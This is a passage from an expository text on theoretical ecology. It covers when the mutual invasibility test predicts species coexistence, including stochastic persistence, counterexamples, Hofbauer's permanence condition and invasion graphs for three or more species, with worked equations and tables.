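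Finally, the invasion growth rate must have the same sign at every long-run state of the resident, including unstable ones. Every Lotka–Volterra model that satisfies the other assumptions meets this requirement, because the invader's growth depends only on the resident's average density, which is the same in every long-run state. Other models may not, such as one McGehee and Armstrong studied in which two predators compete for one prey species. The resident predator and the prey can have both an unstable equilibrium and a stable cycle, and the second predator may have a positive growth rate on the cycle but a negative one at the equilibrium. The second predator then goes extinct from a few exactly balanced starting densities, so the system isn't permanent, although almost any disturbance would move it off such a path.

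An ecologist may not care much about exceptions that involve only unstable states. A more serious problem arises when the invader's growth rate from rarity is positive at one stable state of the resident and negative at another.

### Randomly varying environments

Permanence is too strict when the weather varies at random, because a long enough run of bad years can bring a population below any given density, even if it always recovers later. Schreiber (2011) therefore reviews definitions that require only that populations statistically tend to stay away from extinction.

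Chesson proposed one such definition, stochastic boundedness. A species is stochastically bounded if, for any small probability, such as 1 per cent, there is a positive density such that, at every future date, the chance of finding the species below that density is at most the chosen probability. Many theorists had previously required the distribution of population sizes to converge to a fixed distribution, which Chesson considered too strict.

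Chesson and Ellner proved that two competitors coexist in this sense if both have positive invasion growth rates. They assumed that each year's environment is independent of the last, which excludes droughts that tend to persist from one year to the next. They also assumed that density alone describes each population, so the mix of ages must have no separate effect.

Chesson and Ellner's most important biological assumption is that competition is monotonic, meaning that a larger population of one species this year never leads to fewer of that species or more of its competitor next year. A resident is therefore never more abundant with an invader present than it would be alone, so the test exposes the invader to the strongest competition it could meet from that resident. The assumption excludes populations like those in the Högnäs model, which overshoot their carrying capacity and crash. Chesson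 and Ellner acknowledge that this is a real restriction, although Ellner had by then extended the coexistence result to some such models.

They also showed that a species with a negative invasion growth rate fails to invade with a probability that approaches 1 as its starting density shrinks. Under further assumptions, it is certain to die out if the other species has a positive rate. If both rates are negative, one or the other is certain to die out whatever the starting densities, because a long enough run of unfavourable years can reverse any advantage in numbers. In a constant environment, the starting densities alone would determine which species survived.

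The further assumptions exclude combinations of densities at which bad years do no harm. Chesson and Ellner construct a model in which both invasion growth rates are negative, yet two species that start at a density of exactly 1 stay there forever because good and bad years have no effect at that density. They find such points hard to justify biologically, but note that Allee effects might protect a range of densities in the same way.

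*Persistence in Fluctuating Environments* (Schreiber, Benaïm and Atchadé, 2010) removed the restriction to monotonic competition and allowed any number of species, as long as densities stay bounded. Its proof generalizes the weighted-sum condition to every stationary distribution in which at least one species is missing. For two competitors that can each grow in an empty habitat, the condition is again that both invasion growth rates are positive.

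Their theorem defines persistence by the time species spend near zero density. For any fraction of time, such as 1 per cent, there is a positive density such that, in the long run, the community spends at most that fraction of its time with any species below it. This holds with probability one for a single history, such as one lake's record over many centuries, whereas Chesson's definition concerns the range of possible outcomes at a given date. Schreiber and colleagues show that the two approaches agree if there is enough noise for the community to get from any combination of densities to near any other within a fixed time. The long-run record and the probabilities of outcomes at a late date then converge to the same distribution.

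A persistent population can still be scarce much of the time. Suppose a single species grows logistically, so its per-capita growth rate falls linearly as its density rises. Its growth rate when rare is 0.05 per year, and the weather gives its logarithmic growth a yearly variance of 0.2. In the standard continuous-time model, its density then has a gamma distribution, and it spends about 8 per cent of its time below one hundredth of its average density and 0.8 per cent below one ten-thousandth. These fractions approach zero as the threshold falls, consistent with the theorem, but a real population might not survive its time at such low densities.

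Randomness can also simplify the theory. Hofbauer and Schreiber observe that with enough noise, a resident cannot stay trapped in one of several states, so it has only one long-run distribution. The invader's growth rate then cannot be positive in one resident state and negative in another.

Later work extends the theorem to other kinds of model. *Stochastic Persistence in Infinite Dimensions* proves that populations distributed across continuous space persist if, in every long-run state with a species missing, at least one species has a positive invasion growth rate. A 2018 theorem by Hening and Nguyen gives a condition that is sufficient but not necessary for persistence. *Coexistence and extinction in stochastic Lotka--Volterra systems with Volterra--Lyapunov stable interactions* (2026) builds on that theorem to obtain a coexistence criterion for one class of Lotka–Volterra systems.

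### Competitors on a grid

The models so far in this section describe densities, but plants and many animals compete mainly with their neighbours. In *Mutual invadability implies coexistence in spatial models*, Durrett (2002) considers an infinite grid of sites, each vacant or occupied by one individual. Individuals die at random and send offspring to nearby sites. Neighbouring sites also swap contents at a high rate, which Durrett calls fast stirring.

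Suppose each individual of either species produces offspring at a rate of 2, and an offspring survives only if it lands on a vacant site. Each individual dies at a rate of 1 plus the fraction of neighbouring sites that its own species occupies. If the states of neighbouring sites were independent, a species on its own would fill one third of the grid. Two thirds of the sites would then be vacant, so a rare invader would grow at a rate of 2 × 2/3 − 1, or 1/3. The same holds with the species swapped, so each can invade the other, and each would occupy a fifth of the sites at the predicted equilibrium. Without the extra deaths from crowding, the resident would fill half the grid and the invader's growth rate would be zero.

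Neighbouring sites are not independent, because offspring land near their parents. Durrett proves that if each species can invade in the simplified equations, the two coexist on the grid provided stirring is fast enough. Coexistence here means the grid has a stationary distribution with infinitely many sites in each state.

Durrett's proof uses a function that becomes infinite where a species is missing and decreases along every trajectory that comes near such a state. Durrett builds it in pieces, starting with the corner of the graph where both species are rare and then adding a piece for each axis. The function is also convex, so movement of individuals between places cannot undo its decrease. Both densities therefore stay above a fixed level across a region that widens at a steady speed. With fast stirring, the grid behaves almost like these smooth densities.

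Durrett says that the main mathematical tools were available by 1995 and that the new step was to use the biologists' idea of invasion to construct the function systematically. Durrett applies the method to more than ten families of models, including models of epidemics and genes. The theorem doesn't cover populations whose members hardly move, because their offspring can form lasting clumps that change how much competition a rare species faces.

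### What permanence leaves open

Under permanence, one species can still be much rarer than the other. If $\alpha_{12}$ in the Lotka–Volterra example is 1.24 instead of 0.9, species 1 can still invade, though at only $0.008\,r_1$. The community then settles at about 31 individuals of species 1 and 781 of species 2. Jansen and Sigmund regard this as a weakness of the concept, because a permanent community can remain very close to losing one of its species.

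Permanence also does not imply that population sizes stay constant. A permanent community always has an equilibrium with all species present, but that equilibrium may be unstable, as in the example where two populations alternate between 243 and 1,090.

The theorems also don't guarantee that a finite population will survive forever. Högnäs studies two competitors that satisfy mutual invasibility but whose individuals have random numbers of offspring. Extinction is eventually certain, because in every generation there is a small probability that all individuals die without offspring. The expected time until one of the species is lost grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the size roughly squares the time.

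## When does the test mislead about two species?

Mutual invasibility is neither necessary nor sufficient for coexistence. Two species that would persist together indefinitely can fail the test, and a pair can pass even when one species is bound to disappear. Johnson and Hastings concede both points but still defend the test.

### Pairs that persist but fail the test

A population with a strong Allee effect shrinks when it is sparse. A standard equation for it is

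$$\frac{dN}{dt} = rN\left(\frac{N}{A} - 1\right)\left(1 - \frac{N}{K}\right)$$

where $K$ is the carrying capacity and $A$ is a lower threshold. Dividing by $N$ and letting $N$ approach zero gives a per-capita growth rate of $-r$, so a few individuals always die out. Near $K$, the first bracket is positive and the second changes from positive to negative as $N$ passes $K$, so an established population returns to $K$ after a small disturbance. With $r$ at 0.1 per year, $A$ at 100 and $K$ at 1,000, a population of 50 shrinks at about 0.048 per year and one of 150 grows at about 0.043.

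Suppose the species with the Allee effect shares its habitat with an ordinary Lotka–Volterra competitor that has the same carrying capacity, and each individual of either species counts as half an individual of the other. The two species have a stable joint equilibrium at about 667 each, and both persist unless something reduces the species with the Allee effect below 100, a loss of 85 per cent. But when the ordinary competitor is resident, the species with the Allee effect has an invasion growth rate of $-0.5r$, or −0.05 per year. The ordinary competitor can invade when the other species is resident, so the usual interpretation would wrongly be that it excludes the other species.

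The test correctly shows that this species cannot recover from extreme rarity, but it does not show that the species will become rare. A community that fails the test can still have the weaker kind of persistence that Schreiber linked to frequent small disturbances, which requires only an attractor with all species present. McGehee and Armstrong (1977) defined a persistent community this way in *Some Mathematical Problems Concerning the Ecological Principle of Competitive Exclusion*. Such an attractor lies inside a region whose boundary trajectories cross only inward. They still cross inward after a small change to the equations, so this kind of persistence also tolerates small errors in the model.

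Johnson and Hastings give a second example, two species that cannot live without each other, such as a fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it. Suppose that each population shrinks at 0.1 per year on its own. The partner species raises its growth rate by up to 0.3, with half of that benefit reached at 100 partners, and crowding lowers the rate by 0.1 for every 1,000 of the population's own members. If the two start at equal densities above about 54, they settle at about 1,846 each. The test cannot be applied, because removing one species causes the other to die out, which leaves no resident to invade. In the empty habitat, both species have negative growth rates.

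Two competitors can fail the test and still coexist, even when individuals gain nothing from having neighbours. For example, two plant species might each have a carrying capacity of 1,000 and barely affect the other until their own canopy closes at 950 plants. Below that density, each plant has the competitive effect of 0.1 individuals of the other species, and above it, 1.2. A resident population of 1,000 then has the effect of 1,200 individuals of the other species, which exceeds that species' carrying capacity and keeps it out. Since this holds for both species, the test indicates founder control. Yet if both start at moderate densities, they stay below 950 and settle at about 909 each.

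Flour beetles may provide a real case. In an experiment that Leslie, Park and Mertz published in 1968, 24 of 25 mixed cultures lost one of the two species, but both species lasted 960 days, more than 30 generations, in the remaining culture. This could happen if there is a stable state with both species as well as two states in which only one survives, although a single culture is weak evidence of this.

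Differences between places can have the same effect. Freire, Gjini and Madec (2026), in *Backward bifurcations in spatial replicator models*, model the local shares of two species that spread at random through a varied habitat. In one simulation, species 1 has a growth rate when rare of −0.3 everywhere, while species 2's growth rate when rare falls from 0.5 at one end of the habitat to −1.5 at the other. Over the whole habitat, the invasion growth rates are about −0.30 for species 1 and 0.15 for species 2, which would normally mean that species 2 excludes species 1. Species 2 does exclude species 1 if species 1 starts with a 20 per cent share everywhere, but both persist if species 1 starts with 50 per cent.

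This happens because in three quarters of the habitat neither species can invade the other locally, so a species that already has a large enough share persists there. At the far end, species 1 needs only a sixth of the population to persist. In another simulation, both invasion growth rates are about −0.72, and the three stable outcomes are species 1 alone, species 2 alone, and both together.

In the simplest models, as conditions gradually worsen for one species, its share of the joint equilibrium reaches zero when its invasion growth rate does. In the "backward bifurcation" of the title, the species still has a substantial share at that point, and it persists for a while after the rate turns negative. Freire and colleagues also prove that a species with a positive invasion growth rate always persists in their model, so there the test can err only by missing cases of coexistence.

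### The resident strikes back

The opposite error occurs when an invader's early success changes the resident's behaviour in a way that later eliminates the invader. Mylius and Diekmann (2001), in *The resident strikes back*, found this in a model of organisms that breed once and then die. The residents are annuals, which breed at one year old, and their numbers alternate between low and high years. The invaders are biennials, which breed at two.

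The Högnäs model can represent a simple version of the scenario, with $r$ at 2.36, $K$ at 1,000, and $N$ now counting all the individuals breeding in a given year. Annuals alone again alternate between about 365 and 1,635. They multiply by about 4.5 in uncrowded years and by about 0.22 in crowded ones, so their numbers don't change over each two-year cycle. Suppose biennials do not compete during their extra year of waiting, but a fifth of them die in it. If they breed only in uncrowded years, they multiply by 0.8 × 4.5, or 3.6, every two years. They can therefore invade even though they survive less well than the annuals.

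The table starts with ten biennials that breed in even-numbered years.

| Year | Annuals | Breeding biennials | Annuals one year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 365 | 10 | 1,595 |
| 2 | 391 | 35 | 1,515 |
| 4 | 449 | 108 | 1,276 |
| 6 | 665 | 246 | 820 |
| 8 | 1,254 | 243 | 388 |
| 10 | 1,645 | 60 | 312 |
| 12 | 1,582 | 9 | 392 |
| 14 | 1,646 | 2 | 357 |

As the biennials increase, they crowd the even years, so the annuals leave fewer offspring for the odd years. The odd years become less crowded, so the annuals that breed then leave more offspring for the even years. By year 8 the annuals' cycle has reversed, and the even years are the crowded ones. The biennials cannot change their timing, so they now multiply by only about 0.18 every two years and die out, while the annuals return to their old cycle, shifted by one year. An ecologist who stopped counting after six years would have recorded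 a 25-fold increase in the biennials and missed their extinction.

A weaker invader can persist where a stronger one would be lost. If only 30 per cent of the biennials survive the extra year, they increase slowly and never push the annuals into the opposite cycle. The two then coexist, with about 453 annuals and 37 biennials breeding in even years and 1,510 annuals in odd years. Mylius and Diekmann also report that biennials much inferior to the resident can coexist with it, whereas those only slightly inferior invade and are then lost.

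Annuals can also invade an established population of biennials, so with the right timing this pair satisfies mutual invasibility. The theorems on permanence still hold, because they require the invader's growth rate to have the same sign in every long-run state of the resident. Here, the growth rate of the same biennials is positive when the even years are uncrowded and negative when the odd years are uncrowded. After the reversal, a new group of biennials that breed in odd years could invade, with the same result. Mylius and Diekmann suggest that such strategies might therefore keep appearing and disappearing over long periods. Diekmann, Mylius and ten Donkelaar had earlier called such a resident "invasible, yet invincible" in *Saumon à la Kaitala et Getz, sauce hollandaise* (1999).

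Both species can even be lost. Geritz, Gyllenberg and colleagues (2002), in *Invasion dynamics and attractor inheritance*, treat this outcome, known as evolutionary suicide, as a special case of the resident striking back. For example, if a population needs a minimum number of individuals to find mates, a mutant might outcompete the residents but keep the total lower, and so bring the population below that minimum. Geritz and colleagues conclude that when there are several attractors, invasion growth rates alone generally cannot predict the outcome, and theorists must follow the full dynamics of both populations.

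They also prove that these surprises are mostly impossible when the invader is very similar to the resident. If the two were identical, their combined population would behave exactly as the resident does alone. A slight difference between them disturbs this total a little in each generation, but a population near an attractor stays near it through any number of disturbances if each is small enough. The total therefore stays within a narrow "tube" around the resident's original attractor and cannot switch to another one. How similar the two must be depends on the resident, and may be unrealistic near a point where its attractor changes abruptly.

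The result is reassuring for evolutionary theorists, who often assume that mutations have small effects, but less so for ecologists comparing separate species. It also doesn't apply to the annuals and biennials, because a mutant can't have a life cycle slightly longer than one year.

The test can also mislead when the resident's population dynamics are chaotic. Two almost identical starting densities of the invader can lead to opposite results, and an invader may alternate between outbursts and long periods of extreme rarity, when demographic stochasticity could eliminate it. Geritz and colleagues suspect, but do not prove, that a little environmental noise would remove many of these problems.

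Arnoldi, Barbier and colleagues (2021) argue in *Invasions of ecological communities* that how an invader's growth rate changes with its own density can predict the final outcome, at least for stable communities. This change depends on the resident community as well as the invader, because a growing invader alters the community, which in turn alters the invader's growth.

### Choosing the resident's state

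A resident may also have an unstable state, and the test gives the wrong answer if the ecologist calculates the invasion growth rate there. This can happen in McGehee and Armstrong's model of two predators that share one prey. Each predator's kill rate increases with prey density, but the first predator's rate levels off because it takes time to handle each catch.

This levelling off makes the equilibrium of the first predator and its prey unstable. If prey numbers rise by 10 per cent, each predator kills less than 10 per cent more, so the risk to each prey animal falls and prey numbers rise further. When the prey's own growth rate does not change with density near the equilibrium, the equilibrium is unstable if $x\,p'(x) < p(x)$, where $x$ is the prey density there and $p(x)$ is the number of prey one predator kills per unit of time. The two populations move away from the equilibrium and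 settle into a cycle.

Suppose that the first predator's per-capita growth rate is $x/(x+100) - 0.5$ per year, where $x$ is prey density, so that it is zero at 100 prey. Suppose also, to simplify the cycle, that prey density is 25 half the time and 400 the other half. The predator's growth rate then alternates between −0.3 and 0.3, which averages zero, as it must for a resident. But the average prey density is 212.5, more than twice the equilibrium density, because extra prey raise the predator's growth rate less when prey are already abundant.

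A second predator whose kill rate doesn't level off can use that surplus. If its growth rate is $0.002x - 0.3$, it declines at 0.1 per year at the equilibrium but grows at an average of 0.125 per year on the cycle. An ecologist who solved the equations only for the equilibrium would wrongly conclude that the second predator cannot invade.

Koch's computer simulations suggested in 1974 that two such predators could persist on one prey, and McGehee and Armstrong later proved that they can. They began with two identical predators and adjusted the growth and predation functions in steps until all trajectories near a certain doughnut-shaped region entered it and never left. Every species has a positive density throughout that region. The region need not contain an equilibrium, because an equilibrium would require both predators to break even at exactly the same prey density, which would be a coincidence.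 Hofbauer and Schreiber note that an invader's growth rate can likewise differ in sign between resident states when two prey species share a predator.

If both resident states are stable, neither is the obvious one to use, so the invasion growth rate has no single value. A separate rate for each state still gives the invader's initial growth when the resident is in that state, but the resident may not stay in it, as the biennials show.

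### A steadily changing environment

A steady trend prevents the average growth rate from converging. Barabás and colleagues point out that very slow fluctuations, such as the changes in Earth's orbit that drive ice ages, cause the same problem.

If an invader's growth rate trends up or down over time, the sign of its average can depend on how long the ecologist measures it. Suppose a warming climate reduces the growth rate by 0.001 per year, starting from 0.05. The average is about 0.045 over the first ten years but −0.05 over 200 years. If the invader remained rare throughout, it would increase about 3.5-fold in the first 50 years, return to its starting density after 100, and then decline towards extinction. With a favourable trend, a species that fails the test today might pass it later if it or its seeds survived until then.

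### When the test is safe

A positive result is most reliable when each species' per-capita growth rate falls as either species becomes denser. Johnson and Hastings say that mutual invasibility is then sufficient for two species to coexist, because the condition effectively excludes Allee effects, mutualism and alternative stable states. A growth rate that only falls can cross zero at only one density, so each resident has a single equilibrium.

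This reasoning works for populations that change continuously and can be described by density alone. The annuals and biennials also have growth rates that fall with density, but they breed at fixed times and can overshoot their carrying capacity. Chesson and Ellner exclude such cases by assuming monotonic competition. Ecologists also call this contest competition, in which some individuals get what they need and the rest go without, unlike scramble competition, in which all may get too little.

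A negative result is less reliable even under these conditions. The growth rates of the two plants with closing canopies always fall as density increases. The plants fail the test even though they can persist together.

### Are the alternatives better?

Johnson and Hastings give two reasons for keeping a test that can be wrong. One is that ecologists learn from rules of thumb that are not universally true. That is reasonable, but it would not help someone who needs to know whether a particular species will survive. Their stronger reason is that "alternative coexistence criteria are even worse".

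One alternative is feasibility, which requires only that the equations have an equilibrium with all species at positive densities. Another is local stability, usually of such an equilibrium. The table compares both with mutual invasibility in five examples.

| Example | Joint equilibrium exists | Joint equilibrium is stable | Each species can invade | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra pair with strong competition between species | Yes | No | No | One excludes the other |
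| Competitors, one with an Allee effect | Yes | Yes | No | Both persist unless one falls below its threshold |
| Two competitors that overshoot (the Högnäs model) | Yes | No | Yes | Both persist and keep fluctuating |
| Two predators on one prey | Only by coincidence | No | Yes, on the resident's cycle | Both persist in cycles |
| Annuals and biennials (a fifth die while waiting) | No | No | Yes, with the right timing | The biennials die out |

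Each criterion misjudges two of these five cases. Most of the cases were chosen to be difficult, so comparing the kinds of error each criterion makes is more useful than counting the errors.

Feasibility is best suited to ruling out permanence, because every permanent community has a joint equilibrium. But having a joint equilibrium doesn't mean the species will stay near it, and the two predators can persist without one.

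Johnson and Hastings criticize the search for a stable equilibrium as both too strict and too lenient. It rejects communities that persist in cycles, but it would accept the competitors with the Allee effect even where fires regularly killed 90 per cent of them. Looking for any attractor with all species present, not just an equilibrium, solves the first problem but not the second.

The mutual invasibility test allows for cycles and large disturbances. When it fails for two species, the cause is usually something a biologist can look for in advance, such as difficulty finding mates at low density, dependence on a partner, or a resident that can settle into more than one pattern.

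The most direct alternative is to simulate both populations and count how often they survive. Johnson and Hastings object that the result depends on an arbitrary run length and on starting conditions that are often unknown. Simulation also rarely gives a formula showing which features of the species matter. It is still a useful check on the test, because runs from several starting densities can reveal a threshold or a second joint state, and a long enough run would have shown the biennials dying out.

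## Does the test still work with three or more species?

In 1967, MacArthur and Levins stated the invasion test for any number of species. The test is whether each species can increase when rare after all the others have reached equilibrium without it. Spaak and Schreiber (2023), in *Building modern coexistence theory from the ground up*, call this the naive invasion criterion and note that ecologists still use it widely, although its problems are well known.

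The most common problem is that the other species may not be able to persist without the missing one. For example, if a predator suppresses a dominant competitor, removing the predator can let that competitor drive another species extinct. An ecologist can still let the remaining species settle and then test whether the missing species can invade. But a community can still collapse even if every species in it passes this version of the test.

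### Three competitors in a circle

Robert May and Warren Leonard published the standard example in 1975. Each of three species has an uncrowded growth rate of 1 and a carrying capacity of 1:

$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = N_1(1 - N_1 - aN_2 - bN_3)$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = N_2(1 - bN_1 - N_2 - aN_3)$$

$$\frac{dN_3}{dt} = N_3(1 - aN_1 - bN_2 - N_3)$$

Each species suffers weak competition from one of the others ($a$ is below 1) and strong competition from the other ($b$ is above 1). When species 1 is resident, $N_1$ is 1, so species 3 invades at a rate of $1-a$, while species 2 declines because its growth rate, $1-b$, is negative. Species 1 cannot return once species 3 has taken over, so species 3 excludes it. In the same way, species 2 excludes species 3, and species 1 excludes species 2, as in rock–paper–scissors.

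No two of these species can persist together, so removing any one leaves a single survivor. Without species 1, species 2 excludes species 3, and a few individuals of species 1 can then invade at a growth rate of $1-a$. The other two species can invade in the same way, so all three pass the test for any $b$ above 1.

Whether the three species coexist depends on $b$. If $a$ is 0.5 and $b$ is 1.3, they settle at about 0.36 each. If $b$ is 1.7 instead, they dominate in turn from almost any starting point. Each turn lasts longer than the one before, and the losing species fall closer to extinction each time.

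To see why, suppose that $b$ is 1.7 and that species 1 has just replaced species 2 and dominates for 20 units of time. During that time, species 2 declines at a rate of 0.7, to less than a millionth of its former density. When species 3 takes over, species 2 can recover, but only at a rate of 0.5, so it needs 28 units to become common again. Species 1 declines at 0.7 during those 28 units, to about one 300-millionth of its former density, and then needs 39 units to recover. If $b$ is 1.3, the losing species decline at only 0.3. Species 2 then recovers in 12 units and species 1 in about 7, and the swings die away.

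Each turn is therefore roughly $(b-1)/(1-a)$ times as long as the one before. If $a+b$ is below 2, this ratio is below 1 and the species coexist. If $a+b$ is above 2, the ratio is above 1 and the species approach extinction. The invasion growth rates have the same signs in both cases, so we cannot tell from the signs alone whether the species will coexist.

In the equations, no species ever reaches zero. But one 300-millionth of a real population is usually less than one individual, so one species would soon disappear, and one of the remaining two would then exclude the other.

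### Hofbauer's condition

In the proof for two competitors, a weighted product of the densities had to grow on average wherever a species was missing. Hofbauer's 1981 condition applies the same idea to any number of species. It asks for positive weights $p_1, \dots, p_n$ such that

$$\sum_i p_i\, r_i(\mu) > 0$$

for every long-run state $\mu$ in which at least one species is missing. If such weights exist and densities stay bounded, the community is permanent.

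In the May–Leonard model with equal weights of 1, the sum is 3 in the empty habitat. When one species is resident, it is $(1-a)+(1-b)$, or $2-a-b$, so the three species are permanent if $a+b$ is below 2. If $a+b$ is above 2, no choice of positive weights makes the sum positive for all three residents. The three sums add up to $(p_1+p_2+p_3)(2-a-b)$, which is negative, so at least one of the sums is negative. Hofbauer also proved a converse in 1994. If some set of positive weights makes the sum negative at every state along a cycle like this one, communities that start close enough to the cycle approach it.

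Unequal weights are useful when the species are less evenly matched. The table gives the growth rates for another circle of three competitors, in which every pair has different coefficients.

| Resident | Species 1 | Species 2 | Species 3 | Sum, equal weights | Sum, weights 1, 2 and 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Species 1 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Species 3 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.1 | 0.10 |
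| Species 2 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

With equal weights, the condition fails when species 3 is resident, because species 1 declines faster than species 2 grows. Doubling the weight of species 2 makes the weighted sum of their growth rates positive. It also doubles the contribution of species 2's decline when species 1 is resident, but species 3 grows fast enough there to compensate. With suitable weights, a large gain at one stage of the cycle can therefore offset a loss at another. In a three-species cycle, such weights exist whenever the product of the three invaders' growth rates exceeds the product of the three rates of decline. Here the products are 0.08 and 0.048, so the species coexist.

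Spaak and Schreiber describe the weighted sum as an invasion growth rate for the whole community. They also point out that the condition is sufficient but not necessary, because some communities are permanent even though no weights satisfy it.

### Invasion graphs

Hofbauer and Schreiber asked when the signs of the invasion growth rates are enough to test for stable coexistence. They answered using a diagram called an invasion graph. Each point in it is a subcommunity, a set of species that can persist together without the others. A set qualifies even if its joint equilibrium is unstable, and the empty habitat also counts as a subcommunity.

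An arrow leads from one subcommunity to another if every species that the change would add has a positive invasion growth rate in the first subcommunity, and every species that it would remove has a negative one in the second. One arrow can add several species at once, because a graph limited to single arrivals might miss a cycle.

Suppose that two prey species compete and that a predator eats only the first:

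$$\frac{dN_1}{dt} = N_1(1 - N_1 - 0.5N_2 - P)$$

$$\frac{dN_2}{dt} = N_2(1 - 1.5N_1 - N_2)$$

$$\frac{dP}{dt} = P(N_1 - 0.4)$$

The predator, with density $P$, starves without prey 1, and prey 1 excludes prey 2 if there is no predator. That leaves four subcommunities.

| Subcommunity | Growth rate of prey 1 | Growth rate of prey 2 | Growth rate of predator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty habitat | 1 | 1 | −0.4 |
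| Prey 1 alone | 0 | −0.5 | 0.6 |
| Prey 2 alone | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 |
| Prey 1 and predator | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Arrows lead from the empty habitat to each prey alone, from prey 2 alone to prey 1 alone, and from prey 1 alone to prey 1 with the predator. No path along the arrows returns to its starting point, so the graph has no cycle. In the May–Leonard graph, the arrows form a cycle from species 1 to species 3 to species 2 and back to species 1.

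Hofbauer and Schreiber proved that when the graph has no cycle, the community is permanent if at least one missing species can invade each subcommunity. Apart from technicalities, the converse also holds. In the example, every row of the table has a positive entry, so the three species coexist. They settle at a density of 0.4 each.

Cycles matter because a community with some species near zero spends long periods close to one subcommunity, then moves along an arrow to another. If every subcommunity has an invader, the community cannot stay near any of them forever. If there is also no cycle, it cannot keep moving from one to the next, so the rare species must eventually recover. If there is a cycle, the community can follow it indefinitely, with species coming closer to extinction each time around, as in the May–Leonard model when $a+b$ is above 2.

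Only some subcommunities need to be checked. For a species $i$, a $-i$ community is a subcommunity that lacks $i$ and that no other missing species can invade. When the graph has no cycle, the species coexist if each species $i$ has a positive invasion growth rate in every $-i$ community. In the example, this means testing whether the predator can invade prey 1 alone, whether prey 1 can invade prey 2 alone, and whether prey 2 can invade the community of prey 1 and the predator. Removing each species in turn and letting the others settle leaves these same three communities, so the removal test gives the right answer here, even though only one of the three removals leaves both of the other species alive.

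A species can have several $-i$ communities. Hofbauer and Schreiber give an example with five competitors and nine such communities, three of which species $i$ cannot invade. Two of those three are stable end points, one with species 1, 2 and 5 and the other with species 1, 3 and 4. Neither missing species can invade in either case, so the five species cannot be permanent together.

The signs can also be enough when they don't guarantee that Hofbauer's weights exist. Hofbauer and Schreiber illustrate this with two prey species that show founder control without a predator, each with a carrying capacity of 1 and the same competition coefficient $\alpha$. The predator switches to whichever prey is more common, so it eats very little of the rarer one. If $a$ is now the predator's attack rate and $d$ its death rate, all three species coexist when $a/d$ exceeds $1+\alpha$. In earlier models, a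 predator that did not switch could not make such a pair coexist.

The theorem requires the same assumptions as the two-species result. Lotka–Volterra models with bounded densities almost always satisfy them, and their invasion graphs can be computed by solving only linear equations. Hofbauer and Schreiber conjecture that a similar theorem holds in randomly varying environments.

### The procedure for ecologists

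Spaak and Schreiber turned the theorem into a procedure. An ecologist first finds every subcommunity in a model fitted to data and calculates the invasion growth rates of the species missing from each one. The ecologist then draws the graph and checks it for cycles. If there are none, the ecologist looks for an end state, a community whose members coexist and that no other species can invade. A graph without cycles always has at least one end state.

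In the remaining steps, the ecologist works out why some species coexist in the end state and others are absent. The ecologist first examines each member's growth rate when it invades a community of all the other members, ignoring any such community that cannot persist. This shows why the members coexist. The ecologist also examines the absent species' negative growth rates in the end state to see why they are excluded.

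Spaak and Schreiber applied the procedure to a model of six competing grassland plants. Its graph has no cycle and a single end state, in which every species except species 3 persists. Earlier researchers could not complete their analysis of this community because removing either of two of the five species leaves four that cannot all coexist. Pairwise tests would have been misleading. In pairs, species 6 excludes species 5 and species 4 excludes species 6, but all three persist in the five-species community. Species 5 persists partly because other plants help it.

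The procedure also covers cases where the naive criterion wrongly predicts coexistence. For example, two competitors might warn each other of predators. Each can then invade while the other is common, but predators eliminate both if both are rare. The graph includes the empty habitat, where both species have negative growth rates, so it shows that the pair is not permanent. As with other Allee effects, the two may still persist if both start at high enough densities.

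The main practical difficulty is the number of calculations. Ten species can require up to 5,120 invasion growth rates, and the number more than doubles with each additional species. A method that requires fewer calculations is to simulate the community without each species in turn, from several starting points, and test whether that species can return. But this doesn't show whether the graph has a cycle, so a community like May and Leonard's could pass.

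For graphs with cycles, Spaak and Schreiber suggest applying Hofbauer's condition separately to each group of subcommunities connected by cycles, with different weights for each group. They conjecture that this is sufficient for permanence but have not proved it.

### Which communities have cycles?

Spaak and Schreiber found cycles in only one of the many datasets they examined. Nearly all of the datasets covered species at a single level of the food chain, so they provide little evidence about communities that include predators, where theorists expect cycles more often.

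Later work has extended the theory and looked for ways to rule out cycles in advance. In 2025, Schreiber proved a similar theorem for regularly disturbed populations whose graphs have no cycles. In one of the study's models, which had five grassland species, disturbance drove some species extinct by disrupting the help they gave one another.

Bortolan, Kalita and colleagues (2026) show in *Preventing cycles in Lotka–Volterra systems* that the graph can't contain a cycle if each species affects its own growth more strongly than all the other species combined do, counting both harm and help. An ecologist can check this condition without drawing the graph. They prove this by showing that a weighted sum of the missing species' invasion growth rates falls along every arrow, so a path along the arrows can't return to its starting point.

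This condition is demanding. In a community of ten species, each would have to limit itself more than the other nine together affect it, although weighting the species relaxes this somewhat. The condition is also stronger than necessary for coexistence. In a May–Leonard model where each species competes with only one other ($a = 0$), it holds until $b$ reaches 1, above which the invasion graph has a cycle. But the species still coexist until $b$ reaches 2, so a cycle does not by itself mean that any species will be lost. In every model that satisfies the condition, a joint equilibrium already guarantees coexistence. The result is therefore most useful for predicting how communities assemble, because it shows that a series of invasions must eventually end.

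Cycles can also arise without direct competition. *A five-species counterexample to the Hofbauer–Kon–Saito conjecture on qualitative permanence* (Beldiman and Halanay, 2026) studies a Lotka–Volterra community in which no two species harm each other. The community has an equilibrium with all species present, and every subcommunity can be invaded by at least one species missing from it. Yet from many starting points, the community approaches a cycle of four subcommunities and stays longer and longer in each.

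Species 1 is always present and eats species 2 and 3. Species 4 joins species 1 and 3, and helps species 2 invade and displace species 3. Species 2 supports species 5, which drives out species 4. Without species 4, species 3 replaces species 2, and species 5 disappears too, leaving species 1 and 3 again. An observer would see the community seem stable for long periods with some species missing, then change rapidly when one of them returned from very low numbers.

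The disproved conjecture proposed rules about which species help or harm which, not about the signs of invasion growth rates. Any community that followed the rules and had a joint equilibrium was supposed to be permanent, however strong its interactions. Beldiman and Halanay's example follows the rules but is not permanent for some growth rates. They tested 4,000 random sets of growth rates that allowed a joint equilibrium. About 82 per cent gave a graph without cycles, and hence permanence, while about 8 per cent gave a cycle that attracts nearby communities. For the rest, their test was inconclusive.

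## Does a higher invasion growth rate mean a lower risk of extinction?

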